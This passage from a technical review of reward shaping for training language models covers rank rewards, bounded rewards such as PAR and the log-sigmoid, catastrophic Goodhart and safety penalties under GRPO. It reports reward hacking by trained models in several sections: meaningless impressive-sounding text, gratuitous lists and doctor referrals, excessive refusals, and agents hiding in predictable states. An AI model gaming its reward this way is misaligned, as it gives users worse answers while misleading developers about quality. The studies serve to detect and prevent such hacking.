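
Ranking against fixed references can give nearly identical outputs the same rank. If the eight images all fall between the same two reference images, they get the same rank, and training ignores the differences between them. Training can still exaggerate small differences if the reference images also have nearly identical scores, or if a later step divides small differences in rank by their standard deviation.

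*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses another peculiarity of win rates within a group. They average exactly one half in every group, so the average reward cannot rise as the model improves. The model still learns, because GRPO makes an output more likely when it beats the others, but developers need another measure to see progress.

The constant average also matters when a developer adds a win rate to an ordinary reward. Gao and colleagues prove that when advantages are computed by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, the win rate gets $G/(G-1)$ times its intended weight, which is about 14% too much in a group of eight. They also show that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective. If a judge prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that ranking by a single score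 can't produce, training may keep circling among the three.

### Harmful outputs and deployed models

None of these experiments was designed to measure rare harmful outputs. Matrenok and colleagues judged their models by reward scores, chat win rates and programming tests. Niu and colleagues tested reasoning and writing, and Wang and colleagues mostly tested how well images matched their prompts. Choi and colleagues used rewards, win rates and an instruction-following benchmark with 571 prompts. If each answer had a one-in-10,000 chance of being catastrophic, a single pass through that benchmark would produce no catastrophic answers about 94% of the time.

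Of these experiments, the harmlessness test of Balashankar and colleagues came closest to measuring rare, disastrous failures. It measures how often the worst of four answers from a trained model is better than the worst of four from the reference policy. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear in about one in 2,500 sets of four, and could lower this win rate by at most 0.0004. Seeing even three such failures would take about 30,000 answers from each model. The results therefore support using ranks to improve ordinary answers, but they can't show whether disastrous failures are more common in a rank-trained model than in one trained on raw scores.

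Experiments on small models also don't show how companies train the systems that people use. Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, are a partial example from deployed systems. Matrenok and colleagues report that Meta trained them with several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1. This stage discarded reward magnitudes but did not rank each answer against a set of reference samples. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that QRPO would fit into such a process. Their experiments indicate that the best results would require more than one reference sample per prompt at that penalty strength, with answers from the latest version of the model.

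## Experiments with smooth bounded rewards

Developers can also choose a reward between raw scores and ranks, which reduces the influence of large score gaps without removing it. Such rewards apply a smooth curve to the gap between an output's score and a reference score, and the curve levels off for very good outputs. The curves differ mainly in how they treat very bad outputs.

### Three functions of the same gap

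Let $d = r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the gap between an output's score and the score of one reference output. Three functions of this gap are

$$\mathrm{step}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } d < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} \qquad\quad \ln \sigma(d)$$

Averaging the step over the reference samples gives the rank reward. The sigmoid, σ, is the Bradley–Terry formula, so it gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the output to the reference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) averages the sigmoid over references and calls the result Preference As Reward (PAR). *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the sigmoid, with one reference score for each prompt.

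| Gap | Step | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | about 0 | −40.0 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.007 | −5.0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | −1.3 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.3 |
| +5 | 1 | 0.993 | −0.007 |

All three functions have an upper limit. The sigmoid gives a narrow loss a higher reward than a clear one, but it has almost reached its lower limit at −5, so falling another 35 points reduces the reward by only 0.007. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, and far below the reference it falls by about one point for every point the score drops.

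This changes the result in the earlier example, where policy A always scores 0.60 and policy B scores 0.70 in 99% of cases and −1,000 in the rest. With a reference score of 0.5, the average sigmoid is 0.525 for A and 0.544 for B, so training would favour B, as it does with ranks. The average log-sigmoid is −0.64 for A and −10.6 for B, so training would favour A.

Unlike ranks, both smooth functions depend on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, the sigmoid of what was a one-point loss falls from 0.27 to 0.00005, which is nearly the 0 that a step function gives. On the original scale, the sigmoid counts a lead of 0.1 points as 0.52 of a win, while the step function counts it as a full win.

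### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues designed PAR to prevent reward hacking in PPO. They propose that a reward should have fixed limits, rise quickly at first and then level off. The limits protect PPO's critic, the network that predicts how much reward an output will receive. The critic learns by reducing squared errors, so a few huge rewards can distort its predictions and the advantages that PPO calculates from them. The reward levels off because they observed that models can improve on low scores fairly safely, while very high scores are more open to hacking.

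The sigmoid meets both conditions. At the start of training, the model scores about as well as its references, which puts it on the steepest part of the curve.

Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the totals the critic has to predict is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. At their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is one million, so the theorem explains little about their results. A simpler argument gives a much tighter limit. Apart from the KL penalty, an output receives only one reward, at the end, and a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4.

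In the main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. They compared PAR with unshaped scores and seven other methods, four that reshape the scores and three that change the reward model. The table shows results after one pass through the data. For the win rates, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the rates are corrected for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test marked out of ten.

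| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Unshaped scores | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Scores normalised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Scores clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Scores rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Of the three methods that change the reward model, averaging the weights of five reward models had a win rate of 60.7%, and the other two had 0%.

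Training on unshaped scores severely degraded the model's responses. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced a string of impressive-sounding words with no meaning. In a later experiment on another dataset, a user asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and the model praised Caribbean beaches at length without giving any prices.

### How much of the gain comes from the curve

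Minimum–maximum rescaling maps scores linearly using the lowest and highest scores so far, so it keeps the relative sizes of all the gaps. Its win rate was still within four points of PAR's, which makes the case for discarding magnitude less clear.

Both methods shrink the reward, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. The standard runs used a KL weight of β = 0.005. If the scores span 20 points, rescaling them to span one point is equivalent to raising β to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with unshaped scores. Some of PAR's lead over unshaped scores may therefore come from the stronger penalty, and comparing them across several values of β could measure how much.

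Other results are evidence that the curve itself helps. During a second pass through the training data, the win rate fell with minimum–maximum rescaling and with the averaged reward models, but stayed high with PAR. Fixed ceilings on the raw score also reduced hacking. Clipping around the running mean probably failed because its ceiling rises as the model learns to score higher.

The position of the curve matters too. When Fu and colleagues used a steeper sigmoid and moved it three points to the right, the model learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward. A sigmoid of the raw score, without a reference, also did much worse than PAR. PAR did about as well with one reference sample as with ten. Even with only one reference, the sigmoid varies with the size of the gap between the two scores, unlike a rank.

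The most direct evidence about the size of reward differences comes from comparing the reward model's predictions with DeepSeek-V3's judgements. Predicted and actual win rates rose together until the prediction reached about 0.8, then the relation weakened. In a single comparison, a prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points. This suggests that leads above 1.4 points gave little further information about quality, at least for a reward model that picked the better answer about 70% of the time.

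### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with unshaped scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four starting models and GPT-5-nano as judge. With PPO, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate eventually fell to zero with unshaped scores, while the PAR run remained stable. Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed with unshaped scores but kept a win rate above 60% with PAR. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from the smallest model's PAR run by hand. They preferred that model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%.

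PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unshaped scores, and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen's win rate ended slightly higher with unshaped scores (84%) than with PAR (81%). Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as a sign that much of PAR's benefit comes from a more stable critic. Group normalisation may be another reason, because it magnifies the small differences among flattened rewards, as it does among ranks near 1.

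PAR also had a limited effect on the win rate of a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the model stays near its best for longer, so developers are less likely to stop training too late. DPO often did as well or better on this data. With Llama, DPO reached about 74%, compared with 62% for PAR under GRPO.

### Keeping severity at the bottom

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of success. They call an output good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they want a policy that makes each output more likely according to its probability of being good:

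$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, it matches the reference policy conditioned on a good response if the reward $R$ is the logarithm of the probability of being good. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this reward is $\ln \sigma(d)$. Using the log-rank as the reward leads to best-of-N by the same algebra, with the rank in place of the probability.

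To show the effect on high-scoring answers, Wang and colleagues compare two answers that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by ten. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about ten billion and 1.09. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish between answers this good reliably enough to justify the larger shift.

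The reference score determines the point above which further improvement adds little reward. For helpfulness, they set it at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. They estimated this by scoring 64 answers to each training prompt and fitting models that predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores for a new prompt. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that", so an answer that is already as harmless as a refusal gains little from scoring higher.

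They tested the transform on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets with PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. The reward models had 220 million parameters, and two larger models judged the results. For each dataset, they trained with several KL penalty weights and compared win rates at equal KL divergence, so differences in penalty strength don't skew the results as they might in the PAR comparison.

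The log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw scores at every KL divergence, for both aims and with both judges. At similar KL divergences, answers from models trained with it also had fewer very high and very low scores. Models trained on raw scores were more likely to turn helpful answers into lists and to answer sensitive questions by recommending a doctor or therapist. Both habits earned high scores without necessarily improving the answer.

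The benefit required both parts of the transform. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because subtracting a constant for each prompt does not affect the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt made the results worse. The zero point of the scores can differ between prompts, so a fixed reference may be too high for one prompt and too low for another.

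In the test by Fu and colleagues, by contrast, the log-sigmoid did slightly worse than the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, possibly because the KL penalty was weak. Their β of 0.005 was about a quarter of the smallest that Wang and colleagues used with the log-sigmoid for helpfulness. The log-sigmoid also keeps nearly the full slope of the raw score below the reference, so it limits how much reward a hack can gain above the reference but not how much it can gain by raising a poor answer's score to that level.

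### Making low scores count more

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, go further and enlarge low scores. They borrow from the Inada conditions in economics, under which the first units of a good are extremely valuable and each further unit is worth less. Their formula has an adjustable threshold, an adjustable slope below the threshold and an adjustable curvature above it. The version that did best in validation was

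$$T(r) = \begin{cases} 2r & \text{if } r \le 0 \\ \ln(1+r) & \text{if } r > 0 \end{cases}$$

A score of +5 becomes about 1.8, while −5 becomes −10 and −40 becomes −80. The logarithm has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly.

They applied this curve only to the harmlessness score and added the unchanged helpfulness score. The baseline was the plain sum of both scores. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each reward, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model compared the answers. The table also shows the results of removing either half of the transform. Win rates are against the baseline and leave out ties.

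| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full transform | 75% | 52% |
| Doubled slope below zero only | 65% | 60% |
| Logarithm above zero only | 88% | 7% |

The 75% win rate overstates the advantage because it excludes ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win gives 61%. The baseline model was also a weak point of comparison because it had learned to hack the reward. For example, it ended an answer about hot dog toppings with a warning that it wasn't a doctor.

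Doubling the penalty for low harmlessness scores was enough to beat the baseline on both measures. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not report a run that doubled all harmlessness scores, so the gain may come partly from giving harmlessness more weight in general.

The last row is hard to explain. Using only the logarithm weakens the incentive for harmlessness above zero and leaves it unchanged below zero, so the model should have become less cautious. Instead, it avoided answering so often that its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. This suggests that training runs may vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the curve.

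### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

The KL penalty doesn't always protect against errors in the reward, which is a stronger reason to bound rewards than any of these win rates. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a measured score as the sum of true quality and an error. They prove that if the errors can be large enough, a policy can earn an unlimited average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and barely improving in true quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

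The main condition is that the scores of reference outputs have a heavy upper tail, which means that very high scores become rare more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every $a > 0$,

$$e^{ax} \Pr(r > x) \to \infty \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

Power laws meet this condition, but normal distributions do not. The theorem also requires the reference policy's average score to be finite. Under these conditions, for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an average score above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$.

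The proof raises the probability of scores above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. These outputs then contribute at least $c$ points to the average. Their KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{1}{\Pr(r > t)}$$

which goes to zero as $t$ rises, because with a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

Suppose an output from the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. A new policy raises the probability of a score above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-4}$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 150 points, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.003, so with β = 0.1 the KL penalty is about 0.0003 points. If the reference scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 150 points would require a KL divergence of at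 least 11,250.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't be much better than it, so the extra score must come almost entirely from errors. This part of the argument doesn't require errors to be independent of quality.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case quality might improve as well. If training instead holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, they expect the model to sacrifice quality for more extreme errors.

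If errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Light tails alone do not guarantee this, because errors can depend on quality. For example, if a reward model scores outstanding answers correctly but makes large errors on ordinary ones, the highest scores can belong mostly to ordinary answers that it has overrated.

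Many guarantees for KL-regularised training do not yet cover heavy-tailed errors. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds how far such training falls short of the optimum, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

### Tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, which more closely resemble the inputs a reward model would get in training.

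The smaller model's scores were roughly normal, and so were Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. Random sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so the researchers also used an automated attack to search for high-scoring text. The best text it found scored about 2.2, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points despite a KL divergence of about 13.

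This evidence suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not an immediate danger for these two models. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the tails of the scores rather than of the errors, and a stronger search might find higher scores. It also doesn't explain ordinary reward hacking, which occurs even with light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in practice depend on quality, a case their reassuring theorem doesn't cover.

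### What a bounded reward prevents

If no output can earn more than 1, a rare output cannot dominate the average. In the power-law example, the million-point outputs raise the average rank by only 0.00005. The bound therefore limits how much a rare catastrophe affects a rank-trained model, but also how much an absurdly overrated answer can distort its training.

A result in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends this protection to every policy. If the reference policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the average can rise by at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. Any bounded reward qualifies. For exact ranks, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the limit is

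$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[F] - \frac12 \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{6}}$$

A KL divergence of 0.003 therefore allows a rise of at most about 0.022. At a KL divergence of 1.30, the limit is 0.47, fairly close to the best policy's 0.40. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the optimal policy's exact gain as β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. With ranks and β = 0.1, the two divergences are 1.30 and 2.70, which gives the same 0.40.

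The limit must apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded function of the average score would not help, because a few enormous scores could raise the average enough to bring the function close to its maximum.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards with diminishing returns among current defences against reward hacking. But these rewards do not correct mistakes in how the reward model orders outputs. Suppose one reference output in 10,000 is nonsense that the reward model ranks above everything else. The optimal policy for ranks would produce it in about 0.1% of answers at β = 0.1, 1% at β = 0.01 and 3% at β = 0.003. With raw scores, a large enough scoring error could make nearly every answer nonsense.

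The limit also weakens if a developer refreshes the references. In the earlier calculation for β = 0.1, five rounds raised the share of the top-ranked 0.01% of outputs to 99.8%. If those outputs are nonsense, almost everything the model produces will be nonsense, even though no reward exceeds 1.

### Whether both ends need a limit

Bounding a reward can itself create an error if the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed, so a few days may determine whether it makes or loses money overall. If a developer clips the rewards, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

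Catastrophic Goodhart justifies an upper limit on rewards but not a lower one. With the log-sigmoid, no policy can have an average reward above 0, so a policy cannot earn unlimited reward from one rare error. Training can raise the average by at most the distance from the reference policy's average to 0, which is a fixed amount if that average is finite. A few extremely low scores can make this distance large, but a policy can gain that reward only by producing the low-scoring outputs less often.

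Limiting very low scores can still help by reducing the effect of false alarms, the noise in updates and the instability of the critic. Developers have to weigh these benefits against the loss of information about severity, though scores learned only from comparisons contain little of that information.

A developer can also leave the scores alone and change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which reacts more strongly when a rare output becomes much more likely. For order 2, it is

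$$D_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In the power-law example, the new policy makes million-point outputs $10^{14}$ times as likely. These outputs are so rare that the increase barely affects the KL divergence, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 23.

If the reference scores have a finite standard deviation $s$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a policy can raise the average score by at most $s\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}$. A fixed limit on $D_2$ therefore bounds the gain while preserving the magnitude of every score. Zhang and colleagues prove similar guarantees for a broad class of heavy tails that excludes power laws. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, stronger Rényi penalties kept the measured reward closer to the true reward than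 the KL penalty did. However, a Rényi penalty also discourages large increases in the probability of rare outputs that are truly excellent.

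## Calculations and experiments on safety penalties

Developers often discourage rule-breaking by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$r = q - \lambda v$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $v$ is 1 if the output breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for a violation. Raising λ is meant to make the model break safety rules less often, but whether it does depends on the order in which the developer subtracts the penalty, ranks the outputs and normalises the result.

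### A larger penalty that changes nothing

The scores in the first version of the eight-answer example run from 3.0 down to 0.9. If the answer scored 3.0 breaks a rule and the developer subtracts the penalty λ before ranking the answers, a λ below 0.9 changes nothing, because the violating answer still scores highest. As λ rises from 0.9 to 2.1, that answer drops from first place to last and its advantage falls from +2 to −2. Raising λ further has no effect, so penalties of 3 and 3 million produce identical training.

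The useful range of λ also differs between prompts, because the same deduction can move an answer many places in the ranking on one prompt and none on another.

Ranking against fixed references has the same limit. If 90% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt break a rule, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still breaks it at least 37% of the time, however large λ is. This is the share calculated earlier for a worst class of that size.

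### When every answer breaks the rule

If all eight answers violate the rule equally, the penalty lowers every score by λ and leaves the order unchanged. The best-written violation still gets an advantage of +2, so training makes it more likely. If the prompt asks for instructions for a weapon, this answer may be the most usable set of instructions.

Subtracting the group's mean also cancels the penalty, because the mean falls by λ too. Gao and colleagues prove a related result, that a reward shared by every member of a group has no effect on GRPO's updates. An example is credit given to all eight answers when any one of them solves a problem.

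With raw scores, groups with both kinds of answer largely make up for this cancellation. If a model breaks the rule 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only violations. But in a group with one acceptable answer, the penalty raises that answer's advantage by 7/8 of λ, which can be very large. Averaged over many groups, subtracting the mean shrinks the update by one eighth without changing its direction. Ranks don't allow this compensation, because the acceptable answer gets at most +2 whatever the value of λ.

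### Subtracting the penalty after ranking

A developer can avoid the saturation of λ by ranking quality alone and subtracting the penalty afterwards:

$$R = F(q) - \lambda v$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp\left(\frac{F(q)}{\beta}\right) \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda v}{\beta}\right)$$

The penalty multiplies a violating answer's probability by $\exp(-\lambda/\beta)$ relative to an acceptable answer of the same quality rank. At β = 0.1, this makes the violating answer about 150 times less likely with λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 times less likely with λ = 1.

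The penalty now has the same meaning on every prompt. With λ = 0.3, a violation lowers the reward as much as a drop of 30 percentage points in rank. With λ = 1, the best violating answer gets no more reward than the worst acceptable one.

On the earlier prompt, 90% of reference answers break the rule. If violating and acceptable answers are equally good on average and equally varied, 77% of the optimal policy's answers break it with λ = 0.1, 5.7% with λ = 0.5 and 0.04% with λ = 1.

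The developer can also replace $v$ with a measure of severity, such as 1 for an insult and 1,000 for a lethal instruction. The reward then has no lower limit, so a rare catastrophe can outweigh many small gains in quality. However, the developer must get the severity numbers from something other than ordinary comparisons.

One drawback is that the partition function $Z$ is no longer the same for every prompt, which the QRPO method of Matrenok and colleagues relies on. If a share $s$ of reference answers violates the rule, and quality is unrelated to violation, $Z$ is multiplied by

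$$1 - s + s\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}$$

When $s$ is 1%, this changes $Z$ by at most 1%. When $s$ is 90%, it can change $Z$ by up to a factor of ten, and the developer has to estimate $s$ for the prompt. When $s$ is 100%, the penalty cancels. Penalties can only move probability from violating answers to acceptable ones, so they work only if the reference policy sometimes gives an acceptable answer.

### How normalising the total undoes the repair

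Many training programs normalise whatever reward they receive. If a developer ranks quality, subtracts the penalty and then passes the total to GRPO, the group's standard deviation grows with λ and cancels most of its effect. The table shows the advantage of the violating answer in the eight-answer example. (In the second and third columns λ is in points of the original score, and in the last two it is in units of rank advantage.)

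| λ | Penalise, then rank | Penalise, then normalise | Rank, then penalise | Rank, penalise, then normalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.00 | +1.99 | +2.0 | +1.53 |
| 5 | −2.00 | −2.48 | −3.0 | −1.70 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −2.62 | −8.0 | −2.44 |
| 100 | −2.00 | −2.65 | −98.0 | −2.64 |

Only the fourth column keeps responding to λ. The last column approaches √7, the limit Li and colleagues prove for groups of eight. As λ rises from 10 to 100, the step between neighbouring acceptable answers shrinks from 0.21 to 0.02, so a larger penalty mainly weakens the training signal for quality.

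### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a similar loss of information when developers add several rewards together before applying GRPO. Suppose a model gives two answers to each prompt, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. Since GRPO keeps only the order in a group of two, totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1, although the better answer wins on both counts in the first case. (The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 with the $G-1$ version of the standard deviation.)

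GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. An answer that wins on both rewards gets +1.41, and one that wins on one and ties on the other gets +0.71. A final step normalises the sums across the whole batch. This divides every advantage by the same number, so it preserves the balance between the rewards.

Normalising each reward separately still discards the size of each gap. Suppose a group has two answers, one slightly better written but dangerous, the other slightly worse written but safe. The first gets +0.71 for quality and −0.71 for safety, and the second gets the reverse. With equal weights, both answers total zero, so training favours neither, however severe the danger. If both answers are equally dangerous, the safety reward contributes nothing and training favours the better-written one.

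Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO, averaged over five runs. Adding the raw rewards and subtracting the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so differences in correctness may have outweighed differences in format.

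Their mathematics experiments show how unreliable weights can be. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The length reward was much easier to earn than the reward for correct answers, so the model learned to earn it even at half weight.

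A more effective change was to give the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for safety would be to reward quality only when an answer breaks no rules. If every answer in a group broke a rule, all would earn zero, so training would not favour the best-written violation, but the model would also learn nothing from that group.

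### A small bonus that takes over

When every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation can let a minor reward determine the whole training update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied this in language-model agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. It also earned a small bonus when its predictions of its next observation became more accurate, and lost the same amount when they became less accurate. These bonuses and penalties could total at most 0.1 points per task.

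If every attempt fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and the remaining differences come mostly from the bonus. Let $s_i$ be the unscaled bonus of attempt $i$ and $c$ its coefficient. GRPO then gives

$$A_i = \frac{c\,s_i - c\,\bar s}{c\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient cancels, so making the bonus smaller does not weaken it. (The result assumes that the bonus varies more than the other small terms in the reward, such as a penalty for invalid actions.)

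In the experiments, advantages in these groups reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division. They could exceed the usual limit for a group of four attempts because the training program normalised all the steps of those attempts together, up to about 200 values. Agents learned to stay in predictable situations, where they predicted perfectly but completed nothing. The title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that tries to minimise surprise would not simply sit in a dark room.

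With a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell to 0% or 1% for all three coefficients tested, which covered a tenfold range. Without the bonus, it was about 50%. Wang then tried several changes:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
| Bonus, with ordinary GRPO | 1.0% |
| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Bonus, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
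| Bonus, normalised separately and then scaled down | 31.2% |

Removing only the division restored the original performance, which is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse. Separate normalisation prevented the collapse but still hurt performance, because it also enlarged the bonus, up to a fixed limit. Most of these results come from single runs with a quarter of the usual training budget, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

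A safety penalty cancels in the same way when every answer breaks the rule, and normalisation then magnifies trivial differences in style. But the tool-use result from Liu and colleagues is a reason not to remove the division everywhere.

### Letting training set the penalty

A developer can also specify how much harm is acceptable and let the training program adjust λ. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

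The labels give the cost model a fixed zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Safe answers should have negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs, so the system can recognise when all eight answers in a group are unsafe.

Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead:

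$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness reward, $C$ the cost and $d$ an adjustable margin. The training program subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raises λ when the average cost is too high, and lowers it when there is room to spare. *Safe RLHF-V*, a later version for multimodal models, keeps a moving average of the measured cost for this purpose, as *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) describes.

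Safe RLHF calculates separate advantages for reward and cost. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the combined loss, which divides their weighted total by $1+\lambda$. At λ = 9, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9. Unlike division by the group's standard deviation, this keeps the weight of cost at nine times that of reward, so λ still sets the ratio between them.

Human evaluators rated Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, as both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. Dai and colleagues also report that the adaptive penalty balanced these two goals better than a fixed penalty, which tended to favour one at the expense of the other. Later work has not settled on adaptive penalties. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes making the trade-off while the model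 generates its answer, without changing its weights.

### When normalisation distorts an adaptive penalty

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined adaptive penalties with GRPO and found that the order of operations matters here as well. If the program adds the weighted reward and costs before normalising, each cost has an effective weight of

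$$\lambda_k \frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the standard deviation of cost $k$ within the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the total. The program raises $\lambda_k$ to enforce a rule, but the effective weight also depends on how the other rewards and costs happen to vary. Normalising each part first and weighting it afterwards removes this dependence.

The distortion can make a model either too cautious or not cautious enough. In a small grid world, agents had to reach a goal and were allowed to step on lava or run low on battery at most 1% of the time. Normalising the total drove both violation rates almost to zero, even though the λ values were small. Normalising each part separately let the rates rise towards the permitted 1%, and training was more stable.

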